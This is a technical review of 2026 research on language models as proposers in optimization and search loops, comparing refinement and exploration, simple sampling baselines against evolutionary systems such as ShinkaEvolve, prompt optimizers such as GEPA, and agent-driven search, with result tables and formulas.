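After each evaluation, the proposer can make a small change to a good candidate or write something quite different. When optimizing unknown functions, language models mostly stayed close to their best point. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this is a weakness. In one, the models that refined most reliably were the best optimizers. In the other, models settled on a candidate they found early and did worse than a few lines of ordinary code.

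### Frequent small improvements

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same search program with 15 language models on eight tasks and collected 72,000 candidates. The tasks were routes through 30 and 60 cities, instructions for summarizing dialogues and for simplifying sentences, formulas for two oscillating systems, and two bin-packing problems. In bin packing, each candidate is a short program that chooses a bin for each arriving item.

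All the models started from the same initial candidates. In each of 30 rounds, the program drew two or three parents from the best fifth of the pool, favoring those with higher scores. It put them in the prompt with their scores and asked the model for a better candidate, usually ten times per round. Only the 40 best candidates stayed in the pool, or the ten best when the candidates were instructions. The researchers also measured each model's first-attempt skill as the best score among 12 answers to a prompt without earlier candidates. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for some of the models, which date from 2023 to 2025.

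| Model | First attempt | After round 1 | After round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 46.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 42.8 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.4 | 47.1 | 70.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7 | 45.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.0 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

Models with better first attempts usually had better final results, but there were large exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first round but finished behind several others, while the mid-sized Mistral-24B finished first. On the two route tasks, Mistral-24B's first attempts averaged 11.6, compared with 18.5 for Mistral-7B, but after 30 rounds Mistral-24B had 75.0 and Mistral-7B had 46.9.

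To explain such gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how each search moved.

- The breakthrough rate is the share of rounds that produce a new best score. A run that does so in 9 of its 30 rounds has a rate of 0.3.
- The local refinement rate is the share of valid proposals that score higher than the parents in their prompt.
- The parent-child distance is how much a proposal differs from its parents. Two routes through 30 cities that share 27 of their 30 links are 0.1 apart.
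- Novelty is the distance from a proposal to the most similar earlier candidate.
- Spatial entropy is meant to capture how widely the candidates of one round spread out.

They then fitted formulas that predict the final score from these measures, using data from 119 model-task pairs. The explained variance is the share of the differences in final scores that a formula accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

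| Used to predict the final score | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Average novelty | 0.00 |
| First-attempt skill | 0.10 |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.20 |
| First-attempt skill and breakthrough rate | 0.25 |
| First-attempt skill and parent-child distance | 0.20 |
| The same two and local refinement rate | 0.37 |

The breakthrough rate explained about twice as much as first-attempt skill, and novelty explained nothing. Models that made larger changes to the parent candidates finished lower, but that effect disappeared once the formula included the refinement rate. Large changes therefore probably hurt because they seldom improve on the parents.

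The breakthrough rate is a slightly unfair predictor of the final score. Every run on a task starts from the same pool, so its final score is the starting score plus the sizes of all its breakthroughs, and a run with more breakthroughs tends to finish higher almost automatically. The refinement rate has the same problem to a lesser degree. The formulas also don't include the size of the improvements, so they can't show directly that many small improvements beat a few big ones.

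An experiment gives better evidence. The researchers paired a strong refiner with a weak one of similar first-attempt skill, such as Mistral-24B with Mistral-7B, and let the weak model write a growing share of the proposals. On the 60-city route and on bin packing, the final score fell steeply and steadily as that share rose. On the summarizing instructions, the drop was smaller and less regular. The researchers acknowledge that swapping in another model changes more than the refinement rate, but first-attempt skill alone would not have predicted the drop.

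#### When novelty helped

Over 3,570 rounds, unusual candidates made a breakthrough more likely when the round's spatial entropy was low and less likely when it was high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that novelty helps only while the search stays localized around good candidates.

The entropy formula makes this harder to interpret than it sounds. Let K be a similarity that is 1 for identical candidates and near 0 for very different ones. Each candidate gets a density g, and the entropy H depends on how evenly the densities are shared out:

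$$g_i = \sum_j K(x_i, x_j), \qquad q_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_k g_k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

If the sums run over the ten candidates of one round, entropy is at its maximum, 2.30, both when all ten are identical (each has density 10) and when all ten are completely different (each has density 1). It falls to about 2.06 when five are identical and five are scattered. Low entropy would then mean a cluster with a few strays, and the finding would be that strays help when the rest of the round stays together. That is a plausible account of good search, but it differs from the paper's. Maps of whole runs support the simpler reading, at least for one pair of models. On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro's routes gathered in one region, while Mistral-7B's kept drifting.

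The study has other limits. Each model had only two runs per task. When the researchers varied the temperature, the link between refinement rate and final score was clear on routes but not statistically significant on formulas. The search program also favored refinement. Only candidates in the best-scoring fifth could become parents, so an unusual candidate that needed several more changes to score well had almost no chance of being developed.

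### Tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks in which the first good candidate is usually the wrong one to improve. Settings such as the width of a peak make each task easier or harder.

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, the model moves through a tree of 772 points with hidden rewards and can query only points next to those it has visited. Some branches give high rewards at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and rise steadily. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions are met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which requires four particular switches to all be right. Those four switches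 appear in no other condition.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple heuristic for each task. On HillSearch, it uses 80 percent of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest on points near the best one. On MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half of its queries and then flips one switch at a time. The table gives the average share of the maximum reward, first for a single run of 48 queries and then for the best of four separate runs of 12 queries each.

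| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.68 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Simple heuristic, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

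In a single run, every model did worse than the heuristic. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. On TreeSearch, the models tended to pick a branch and follow it to the end, even if it was poor. More queries helped little. GPT-5 mini scored 0.67 on TreeSearch with 36 queries, 0.64 with 48 and 0.73 with 60. With longer reasoning, it did worse on both HillSearch and TreeSearch.

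The heuristics had an advantage because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a rule like "look everywhere first" is not hard to think of, and the prompt told the models how many queries they had.

#### Pressing buttons

The classic test of exploration is the bandit problem. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid out 60 percent of the time, and each of the others paid out 40 percent of the time. In more than 60 percent of the 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it.

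A purely greedy rule, which presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward, fails in the same way. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first press is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. When both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero, so the rule never returns to the best button. That alone makes it fail in at least about 35 percent of runs.

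Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. The model was GPT-4, and the prompt included a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's presses and average payout instead of the raw record. GPT-4 failed when the raw record replaced the summary in the same prompt.

Weak arithmetic helps explain the earlier failures, since a model that can't tell which option is ahead can't balance exploration with exploitation. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested the two skills separately. To test exploitation, it gave models a finished record for five buttons and asked which had performed best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, but GPT-5 mini was right every time. When the best action also depended on several changing numbers, or on a described scene, even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression.

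In one test of exploration, a model was asked once for a short list of candidates, and a standard bandit algorithm chose among them for 1,000 rounds. With ten films suggested by Mistral-7B from a catalog of 1,682, the algorithm earned a total reward of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. The models also did well at suggesting titles for research abstracts and answers to philosophical questions.

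The study tests a different kind of exploration from HillSearch, which may be why its finding that language models are better at exploring than at exploiting seems to contradict the HillSearch result. In the study, exploring means naming sensible options in a semantically rich space before seeing any scores, which tests the model's prior. HillSearch gives the model only a range of numbers, where the prior is almost no help and exploring means deliberately using queries on unpromising places.

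### Connected and isolated optima

MaxSatSearch shows why refinement can work well on one task and fail on another. A greedy search that flips one switch at a time and accepts only strict improvements can reach the big reward if its starting guess has at least three of the four special switches right, because at most one flip is missing. If two or more are wrong, flipping one of them earns nothing, as with the paired letters in the LIGHTHOUSE example. Only five of the 16 possible settings of those switches are close enough, so a random start leaves the search stuck 69 percent of the time. Its reward then can't exceed a third of the maximum, because the 80 copies stay unmet.

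The heuristic tries 24 random settings, each with a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four switches right, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 percent. Trying unrelated candidates is the better method here.

In most of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose, by contrast, a chain of small improvements leads from an ordinary candidate to a very good one. Reversing a stretch of a route can shorten it slightly, and a shorter route is usually a good start for finding a still shorter one. Changing a constant in a formula can reduce its error a little. A model that reliably finds the next improvement does better on these tasks than one that loses its progress by jumping to very different candidates.

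The two studies also compare different things. The novelty figures compare one model with another, and a weak model can produce many novel candidates because it fails to keep what was good about the parents. The figures therefore don't show whether a given model would do better if its search program made it explore more. The experiments that change the program test this more directly.

### Restarts, summaries and variety

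The simplest change is to split the budget among separate runs and keep the best result. An ideal searcher could not gain from this, because a single run could ask every question that the separate runs ask and use the earlier answers as well. The models gained anyway, as the second numbers in the table of trap tasks show. JafariRaviz and colleagues work out when this happens. If q(x) is the chance that a run with budget x succeeds, p separate runs are better than one when

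$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

Splitting a query budget between two runs helps when success is rare and the later part of a run adds little, which is what happens when a model commits to its first find. For example, suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget. If a run of 48 queries succeeds 10 percent of the time, a run of 24 succeeds about 7 percent of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 14 percent of the time. If a run of 48 succeeds 90 percent of the time, at least one of two runs of 24 succeeds only 87 percent of the time. Splitting made no difference for GPT-5 on MaxSatSearch, where the single run was already fairly good.

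Another remedy is to delete the record of the run every few queries and continue from a summary. With Qwen2.5-7B and 48 queries, the best number of summaries raised the score from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The HillSearch summary added no new data, but the program that wrote it listed the points in order and marked the unexplored gaps between them, which is a good part of the exploring.

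Stronger models may not benefit from having their records cut. Hu and colleagues compared prompts that held only the past candidates and scores with one continuous conversation that also kept the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Opus 5 did best with the continuous conversation. The summaries probably help small models because they use long records poorly.

#### Asking for something different

Even without any scores to guide it, a model that repeatedly rewrites a program tends to return to earlier versions. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs steer a simple agent around a grid. Two programs counted as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as "left" or "right". In 87 percent of the chains, fewer than 20 different structures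 appeared, while random changes in the style of classical genetic programming produced about 143. In many chains the model ended up alternating between two programs.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as random change. A gap is expected here, since the first prompt asks for small changes, but other prompts with nearly the same meaning also gave very different results. The number also varied by model, from as few as one structure in 300 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 mini with reasoning. These comparisons between models rest on single chains, and a more ordinary programming language might give different results. The test needs no evaluator, so anyone can run it on a prompt before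 starting a search.

A proposer can also write several candidates in one answer, so that each can differ from the ones before it. In *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the model returns up to seven programs per call and attaches a probability to each. The search does not use the probabilities, which serve only to encourage variety. If three calls in a row yield nothing worth keeping, the search asks for two more programs per call, and if all three succeed, it asks for two fewer.

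When the model wrote seven programs per call for packing 26 circles, the first improved on its parent in 9.1 percent of calls, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7 percent. Seven attempts should succeed more often than one, so a second test kept the number of programs equal. On a mathematical problem where lower is better, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.331 when it wrote the programs together and 0.347 when it wrote the same number in separate calls from the same prompt, with about 800 programs evaluated in each search. This result covers only one problem and one model. There is stronger evidence that the method reduces the number of calls. Over eight tasks and two Gemini models, it used 73 percent fewer calls than a search that asks for one program at a time, and it ended with the better score in 13 of 16 comparisons.

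Adapting the number of programs the model wrote at a time also saved evaluations, mostly early in the run. The adaptive version needed 212 programs to reach a score of 2.635 on the circle problem, compared with 369 when the model always wrote three at a time and 567 when it always wrote seven. After 800 programs, the final scores were nearly the same.

Variety can also come from training. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for producing sets of answers that are accurate as a group and differ in their reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed several tries. The tests covered reasoning questions, so it is still unknown whether the training also helps in a long search guided by scores.

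### Steering the prompt with Bayesian optimization

Restarting the search or asking the model for variety adds exploration, but neither uses the scores to decide where to explore. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian optimizer to make that decision. Its method, BOPRO, builds on OPRO, which always puts the highest-scoring candidates in the prompt.

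BOPRO embeds every candidate, so texts with similar meanings should lie close together. Standard Bayesian optimization then picks a promising or poorly explored point in the embedding space, which may not correspond to any existing text. That point can't be translated directly into words, so BOPRO shows the language model the earlier candidates closest to it and asks for more. The optimizer influences new candidates only by choosing these examples.

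The researchers illustrate this with a game that scores each guess by how similar its meaning is to that of a hidden word. Suppose the hidden word is "wordsmith" and the guesses so far are "word" (0.7), "sentence" (0.65), "lock" (0.5) and "metal" (0.49). OPRO would show the model "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might show it "lock" and "metal", which could lead it to guess "locksmith" and then "wordsmith".

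They tested this game with Mistral Large, a 2024 model, allowing 1,000 guesses from each of 50 starting positions. OPRO improved quickly but then stalled for most of the run, while BOPRO kept finding words and ended at least 10 percentage points ahead. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, BOPRO found the hidden word in 67 to 77 percent of games, depending on the rule for choosing the next point, compared with 14 percent for independent draws.

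On molecules for 58 protein targets, BOPRO scored slightly higher than OPRO on average and proposed 17 percent fewer invalid molecules. OPRO's candidates grew about 40 percent longer, which slowed evaluation so much that OPRO finished only 12 of the 58 targets in two days.

BOPRO did worse than both OPRO and independent sampling at writing programs that reproduce the rule behind a row of colored cells. The researchers had kept only puzzles that 100 independent draws had not solved, which should have put independent sampling at a disadvantage.

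The cause seems to be the embedding. Two programs that differ by a single "less than" sign have nearly identical embeddings, yet one may solve the puzzle while the other produces nonsense. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted pairs of programs, many close neighbors had very different scores. The surrogate relies on neighbors having similar scores. In the hidden-word task they do, almost by definition, because the score is itself a similarity between embeddings, though from a different embedding model.

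On the same puzzles, the best strategy also depended on how well the first programs scored. When they scored well, OPRO's greedy choice of examples worked best. When they scored badly, OPRO fell far behind, and independent draws and one version of BOPRO did best. If the early candidates are poor, putting the best of them in the prompt mostly keeps the model working on a bad idea.

#### Letting the model write its own search

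A model that can run code can write a short program that spreads points over the whole range, instead of relying on its own habits to choose the next candidate. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two roles. In one, it received the history and wrote the next candidate directly. In the other, it was an agent that could analyze the data, write code and build its own tools before each evaluation. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when good results come early.

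| Task family | Direct proposals | Agent with code | Best numerical optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.592 |
| Settings for machine learning | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Database tuning | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.660 |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 |

On molecule design, the fifth family, the agent scored 0.840 and direct proposals scored 0.565. The budget counted only evaluations, not the agent's extra computing. Giving the agent a ready-made Bayesian optimizer did not help on average. Over eight tasks, the mean score was 0.589 without the tool and 0.574 with it, although on one database task the tool raised the score from 0.503 to 0.680. When numerical optimizers took over a search that the agent had begun, they could keep building on its progress. On tasks of this kind, the language model can find the promising region and a numerical method can then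 refine the candidates.

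## Do elaborate search procedures beat simple sampling?

Restarts, islands, tree search and Bayesian steering all lengthen the prompts, add calls to the model, or delay new candidates until earlier ones are scored. Best-of-N sampling does none of this, so the same money buys many more candidates. Papers that introduce a search system often don't compare it with best-of-N sampling on the same budget, or they allow sampling only as many candidates as the system wrote. In 2026 several groups compared elaborate and simple procedures more carefully, and the simple ones usually did about as well.

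### Two baselines against ShinkaEvolve

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two procedures that each fit in a single Python file. Independent sampling is best-of-N. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs in each of ten generations, then starts afresh. The first generation is prompted with the task description alone. Each later prompt also includes three programs from the previous generation with their scores, chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran. ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, has islands, weighted parent selection, a check for near-duplicates and tens of settings.

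The main test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain prompts. ShinkaEvolve probably got a fair trial, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which built it, ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped with the runs, and the researchers adjusted its settings after finding that the defaults were not competitive.

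| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
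| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. On two of those six, every method reached the same value, so sequential sampling had four wins and three losses. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. This is too little evidence to rank the methods, but it shows that ShinkaEvolve's extra parts gave it no clear lead. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much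 larger.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, and all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. Models often list the spheres' positions directly instead of extending a known arrangement, and a search procedure can do little to change that.

On ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten hard programming-contest tasks, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight tasks when each method wrote 50 programs per task. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve sometimes uses a proposal on a small edit when a full rewrite would do better, and that building strictly on earlier programs can lead it to a poor approach. Fifty programs is also a short run for a system designed to maintain a varied population.

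The baselines did less well on MLE-bench, where each method had 24 hours and one graphics card for each of ten machine-learning competitions. They were compared with AIDE, a tree search designed for such competitions. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE on six of the ten, but independent sampling did so on only two. First drafts almost never ran, since a training script can fail on many small details of the data. Even the simplest method therefore needed a loop that returned the errors to the model until the script worked.

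### Hints, formulations and lucky scores

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints: the best known result, advice to use circles of varying size, and the name of a numerical routine for computing the radii. The system reached its published packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three runs with a plain prompt. The difference could be luck, because four successes placed at random among six runs would include all three runs with hints one time in five.

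When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same hints to the baselines, the score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. They suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, and so don't help methods that make different ones. When papers compare systems that each use their own prompt, the difference in scores may come from the hints.

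The formulation of a problem can matter much more than the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The task is to find a function for which both stop being negative as close to zero as possible. The usual formulation builds the function from four standard pieces, and the search chooses their weights. The best result before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every method in the table reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as searching within the usual one had.

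Restricting the search space lowered the scores. When the rules limited each circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods found the same packing score, 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. In these problems, the methods reached the best score the formulation allowed, so a better search procedure could not have helped.

The last experiment searched for scaffolds, programs that chain several model calls to answer one question. It compared two published systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with independent sampling on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The scaffolds used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, with at most ten calls per question. Each candidate answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times, and the winner of each search was then tested on the 2025 questions. Every winner's accuracy dropped by more than 10 percent. A hand-written scaffold that asks the question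 several times and returns the most common answer dropped only about 5 percent, and it was more accurate than all the winners on the 2025 questions.

The search had mostly picked scaffolds with lucky scores. When the researchers tested the winners ten times instead of three, their 2024 scores fell too. The scaffold from ShinkaEvolve then beat the one from independent sampling in 49 percent of pairings. The researchers next kept the sampling but retested the best fifth of the sampled scaffolds more times and chose among those. The new winner did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

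### Greedy search and the single basin

A search that does use scores to choose its next parent can still be very simple. In March 2026, Li tested whether anything beyond greedy search helps when the proposer is a strong model. The proposer was Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent that read training logs and error reports before each proposal. In the table, the test results for greedy search and annealing are averages over three runs, and those for the other methods come from searches of 20 to 50 trials.

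| Task | Start | Greedy search | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for diagnosing breast cancer | 86.0% | 95.9% | annealing 94.1% |
| Settings for training an image classifier | 84.5% | 85.2% | random search 85.5% |
| Settings for fine-tuning a small language model | 89.5% | 92.4% | Bayesian optimization 92.2% |
| Settings for predicting income from census data | 0.9297 | 0.9314 | annealing 0.9313, CMA-ES 0.9317 |

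Greedy search needed fewer evaluations, about 13 on the census task compared with 28 for annealing and 50 for CMA-ES. On the image task, 60 percent of the randomly chosen settings produced a useless classifier, while none of the agent's proposals did.

Li's explanation is that a strong prior keeps nearly all the proposals in one basin, a set of candidates from which improving steps all lead to the same peak. Annealing helps a search move between basins, so here it only wastes evaluations.

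The census runs fit this account. All the agents settled on decision trees of depth 5 to 7 with similar settings, even when three agents worked in parallel and were told to look in different places. Consulting a second model, OpenAI's Codex, did not raise the score. Two of the three image runs ended with identical configurations across all 16 settings. CMA-ES found a good census configuration that no agent proposed, with trees of depth 8, a strong penalty on extra splits and almost no penalty on large output values. The agents' narrow prior therefore makes greedy search sufficient but also limits how good the result can be.

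Li adds a second argument. Suppose no proposal ever scores more than ε below the current candidate. Annealing at temperature T then accepts every proposal with a probability of at least

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\right)$$

If ε is 0.01 and T is 0.05, that is 82 percent, so the search drifts almost at random. Lowering T could fix this.

The evidence is limited because Li tried annealing on only two of the four tasks. With three runs per setting, Li considers differences below about 0.005 too small to detect, and every difference on the census task is below that. On the cancer task, the lead of 1.8 points amounts to two of the 114 test patients. Annealing runs on that task also lasted only 6.7 rounds on average and never reached the nearly greedy phase in which annealing normally settles on a peak. In the seventh round, annealing still accepted a quarter of the rule sets that misdiagnosed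 one more patient.

All four tasks are standard machine-learning problems, on which the model has a strong prior that may include remembered solutions. Greedy search did much worse on tasks designed with traps, such as the hidden switches of MaxSatSearch, where it usually gets stuck.

### An audit of prompt optimizers

Most prompt optimizers add steps to a basic procedure of generating prompts and selecting the best by score. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) removes the added steps to measure what they contribute. Its control, which is close to Automatic Prompt Engineer from 2022, draws new training examples for each proposal and keeps the prompt that scores best on a validation set.

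In November 2026, Chen compared this control with GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading full records of failures, and MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian optimization to choose combinations of instructions and examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the prompts and answered the questions. The scores are percentages from single runs.

| Task | Untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Control | Rollouts, GEPA / control |
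|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 / 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 / 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 / 920 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 / 620 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 / 620 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 / 320 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 / 1,761 |

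The control tied with GEPA on average while using 55 percent fewer rollouts, and it cost $7.70 per task instead of $11.34. The tie depends on the HoVer result. The control's first run on HoVer used 620 rollouts and scored 45.7, so Chen gave it as many rollouts as GEPA and reported the better result. If the average included the first run instead, the control would no longer tie with GEPA, but its average of 59.6 would still be good for 687 rollouts per task, about a sixth of what GEPA used.

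GEPA was ahead on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. It led by six points on HotpotQA and almost five on LiveBench-Math, and with the open model Qwen3 8B it also led by four points on AIME. More rollouts did not fully close these gaps. On HotpotQA, six times the budget raised the control's score to 63.7 with GPT-4.1 mini but left it about the same with Qwen3 8B. On LiveBench-Math, three times the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

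The control did best when the prompt mainly had to state a clear rule, such as how to remove private details in PUPA. Its prompt for that task was 270 tokens long. GEPA's was 1,180 tokens, many of them describing exceptions drawn from particular training examples, and scored four points lower. A shorter prompt also costs less on every later call.

Chen separately tested policy-gradient training, which adjusts the weights of the model that writes the prompts so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. StablePrompt does this with a reinforcement learning method called PPO. Chen compared it with a version that froze the weights and kept everything else the same, using Google's older Gemma 7B model and three runs per setting. On one set of classification tasks, the frozen version scored 77.1 and the trained version 76.7. Training raised scores by about two points on text generation and on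 MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

On a set of 24 simple tasks, more samples could replace weight updates at a lower price. After 30 passes through the data, training scored 48.7 and the version with frozen weights scored 44.3, but the frozen version reached 48.6 after 100 passes. That longer run cost $5.90, compared with $9.98 for training.

### Evidence for longer searches

*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) reports an advantage for evolution. Least squares means finding the numbers x that make Ax as close as possible to b, where A is a large data table with many more rows than columns. Standard solvers are slow because they are designed to be accurate. ShinkaEvolve searched for faster programs that still met a set accuracy, using a mix of 2026 models from OpenAI and Google to propose changes.

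For each of two families of tables, the researchers generated 200 programs in one long evolutionary run, 200 split across 2, 5 or 10 shorter runs, and 200 as independent samples from prompts that also included the starting program and its score. On one family, the program from the single long run was 1.15 times as fast as the best sample and 1.23 times as fast as the best program from two runs. On the other, the evolutionary versions performed about equally well, and the program from the single run was 1.16 times as fast as the best sample.

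Oddly, two restarts did worse than no evolution on one family, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect. The comparison also counted programs instead of tokens, and a sampled program usually takes fewer tokens than an evolved one. The prompt mattered more than the search method. When the researchers gave the model a basic solver and little context, 200 samples produced nothing better than the starting program on either family.

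A 15 percent gain can still be worthwhile because a full search cost about $10 and took around three hours, and the discovered solver may run thousands of times afterwards. Pirazzini and Lange estimate that the search pays for itself after 500 to 70,000 uses, depending on the task and the solver being replaced.

A smaller result points the same way. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run from Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone improved little after the first samples. This comparison also matched the number of proposals but not their cost.

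#### An agent in charge

In ReASearch, which Li and colleagues built in August 2026, one agent chooses the parents and decides how to use the budget. The agent can evaluate a candidate, run Python code, edit files, and write down lessons for later.

In a comparison on prompt optimization, ReASearch and GEPA both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose prompts and made the same number of calls to the model that answered the questions. ReASearch scored slightly higher on three tasks, such as HotpotQA, where it reached 67.6 percent and GEPA 65.8. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a coding agent works through a command line. ReASearch scored 53.3 percent there, compared with 42.2 for GEPA and 35.6 for the untuned prompt.

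The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a program must reproduce a hidden rule. ReASearch solved 50.0 percent of the test puzzles, while AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system, solved 12.5 percent. ShinkaEvolve scored higher on transaction scheduling, 4,329 to 4,237. The agent's best step on that task was cutting its program from 1,752 lines to 244, which raised the score by 51 percent.

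In one image classification task, the agent found a fault that a sampler couldn't, because finding it required measurements from the particular machine. Each training run was limited to five minutes. The agent timed the script and worked out that only 60 to 100 passes through the data would fit. The script lowered the learning rate over 200 passes, so training always stopped before the schedule finished. Setting the schedule to 100 passes raised accuracy from 65.8 to 79.9 percent.

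Li and colleagues did not compare ReASearch with plain sampling, so the results don't show how much the agent's choices added. For the program tasks, the budget counted only calls to the official evaluator, not the agent's own experiments in Python. More than 70 percent of its tool calls on prompts and programs went to Python. On a puzzle with worked examples, it could test a rule many times before using one official evaluation.

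ReASearch also keeps more of the earlier search procedures than its description suggests. At every turn, a program puts the best result, the last 20 experiments and the saved lessons back into the prompt. It adds a warning after three evaluations without progress and another after seven. For training scripts, the instructions call for greedy search, in which the model edits the script, runs it, and then keeps or undoes the change.

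Li and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, equivalent instructions without these reminders. It reached 78.6 percent on the image task, compared with 84.0 for ReASearch, though the two tied on training a small language model. The researchers credit the reminders for the gap. Removing the memory also lowered ReASearch's AIME score from 52.0 to 49.3, below GEPA's 50.7. Reminding the agent where the search stands is a simple addition, and it seems to have been worth including.

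### When the extra cost pays off

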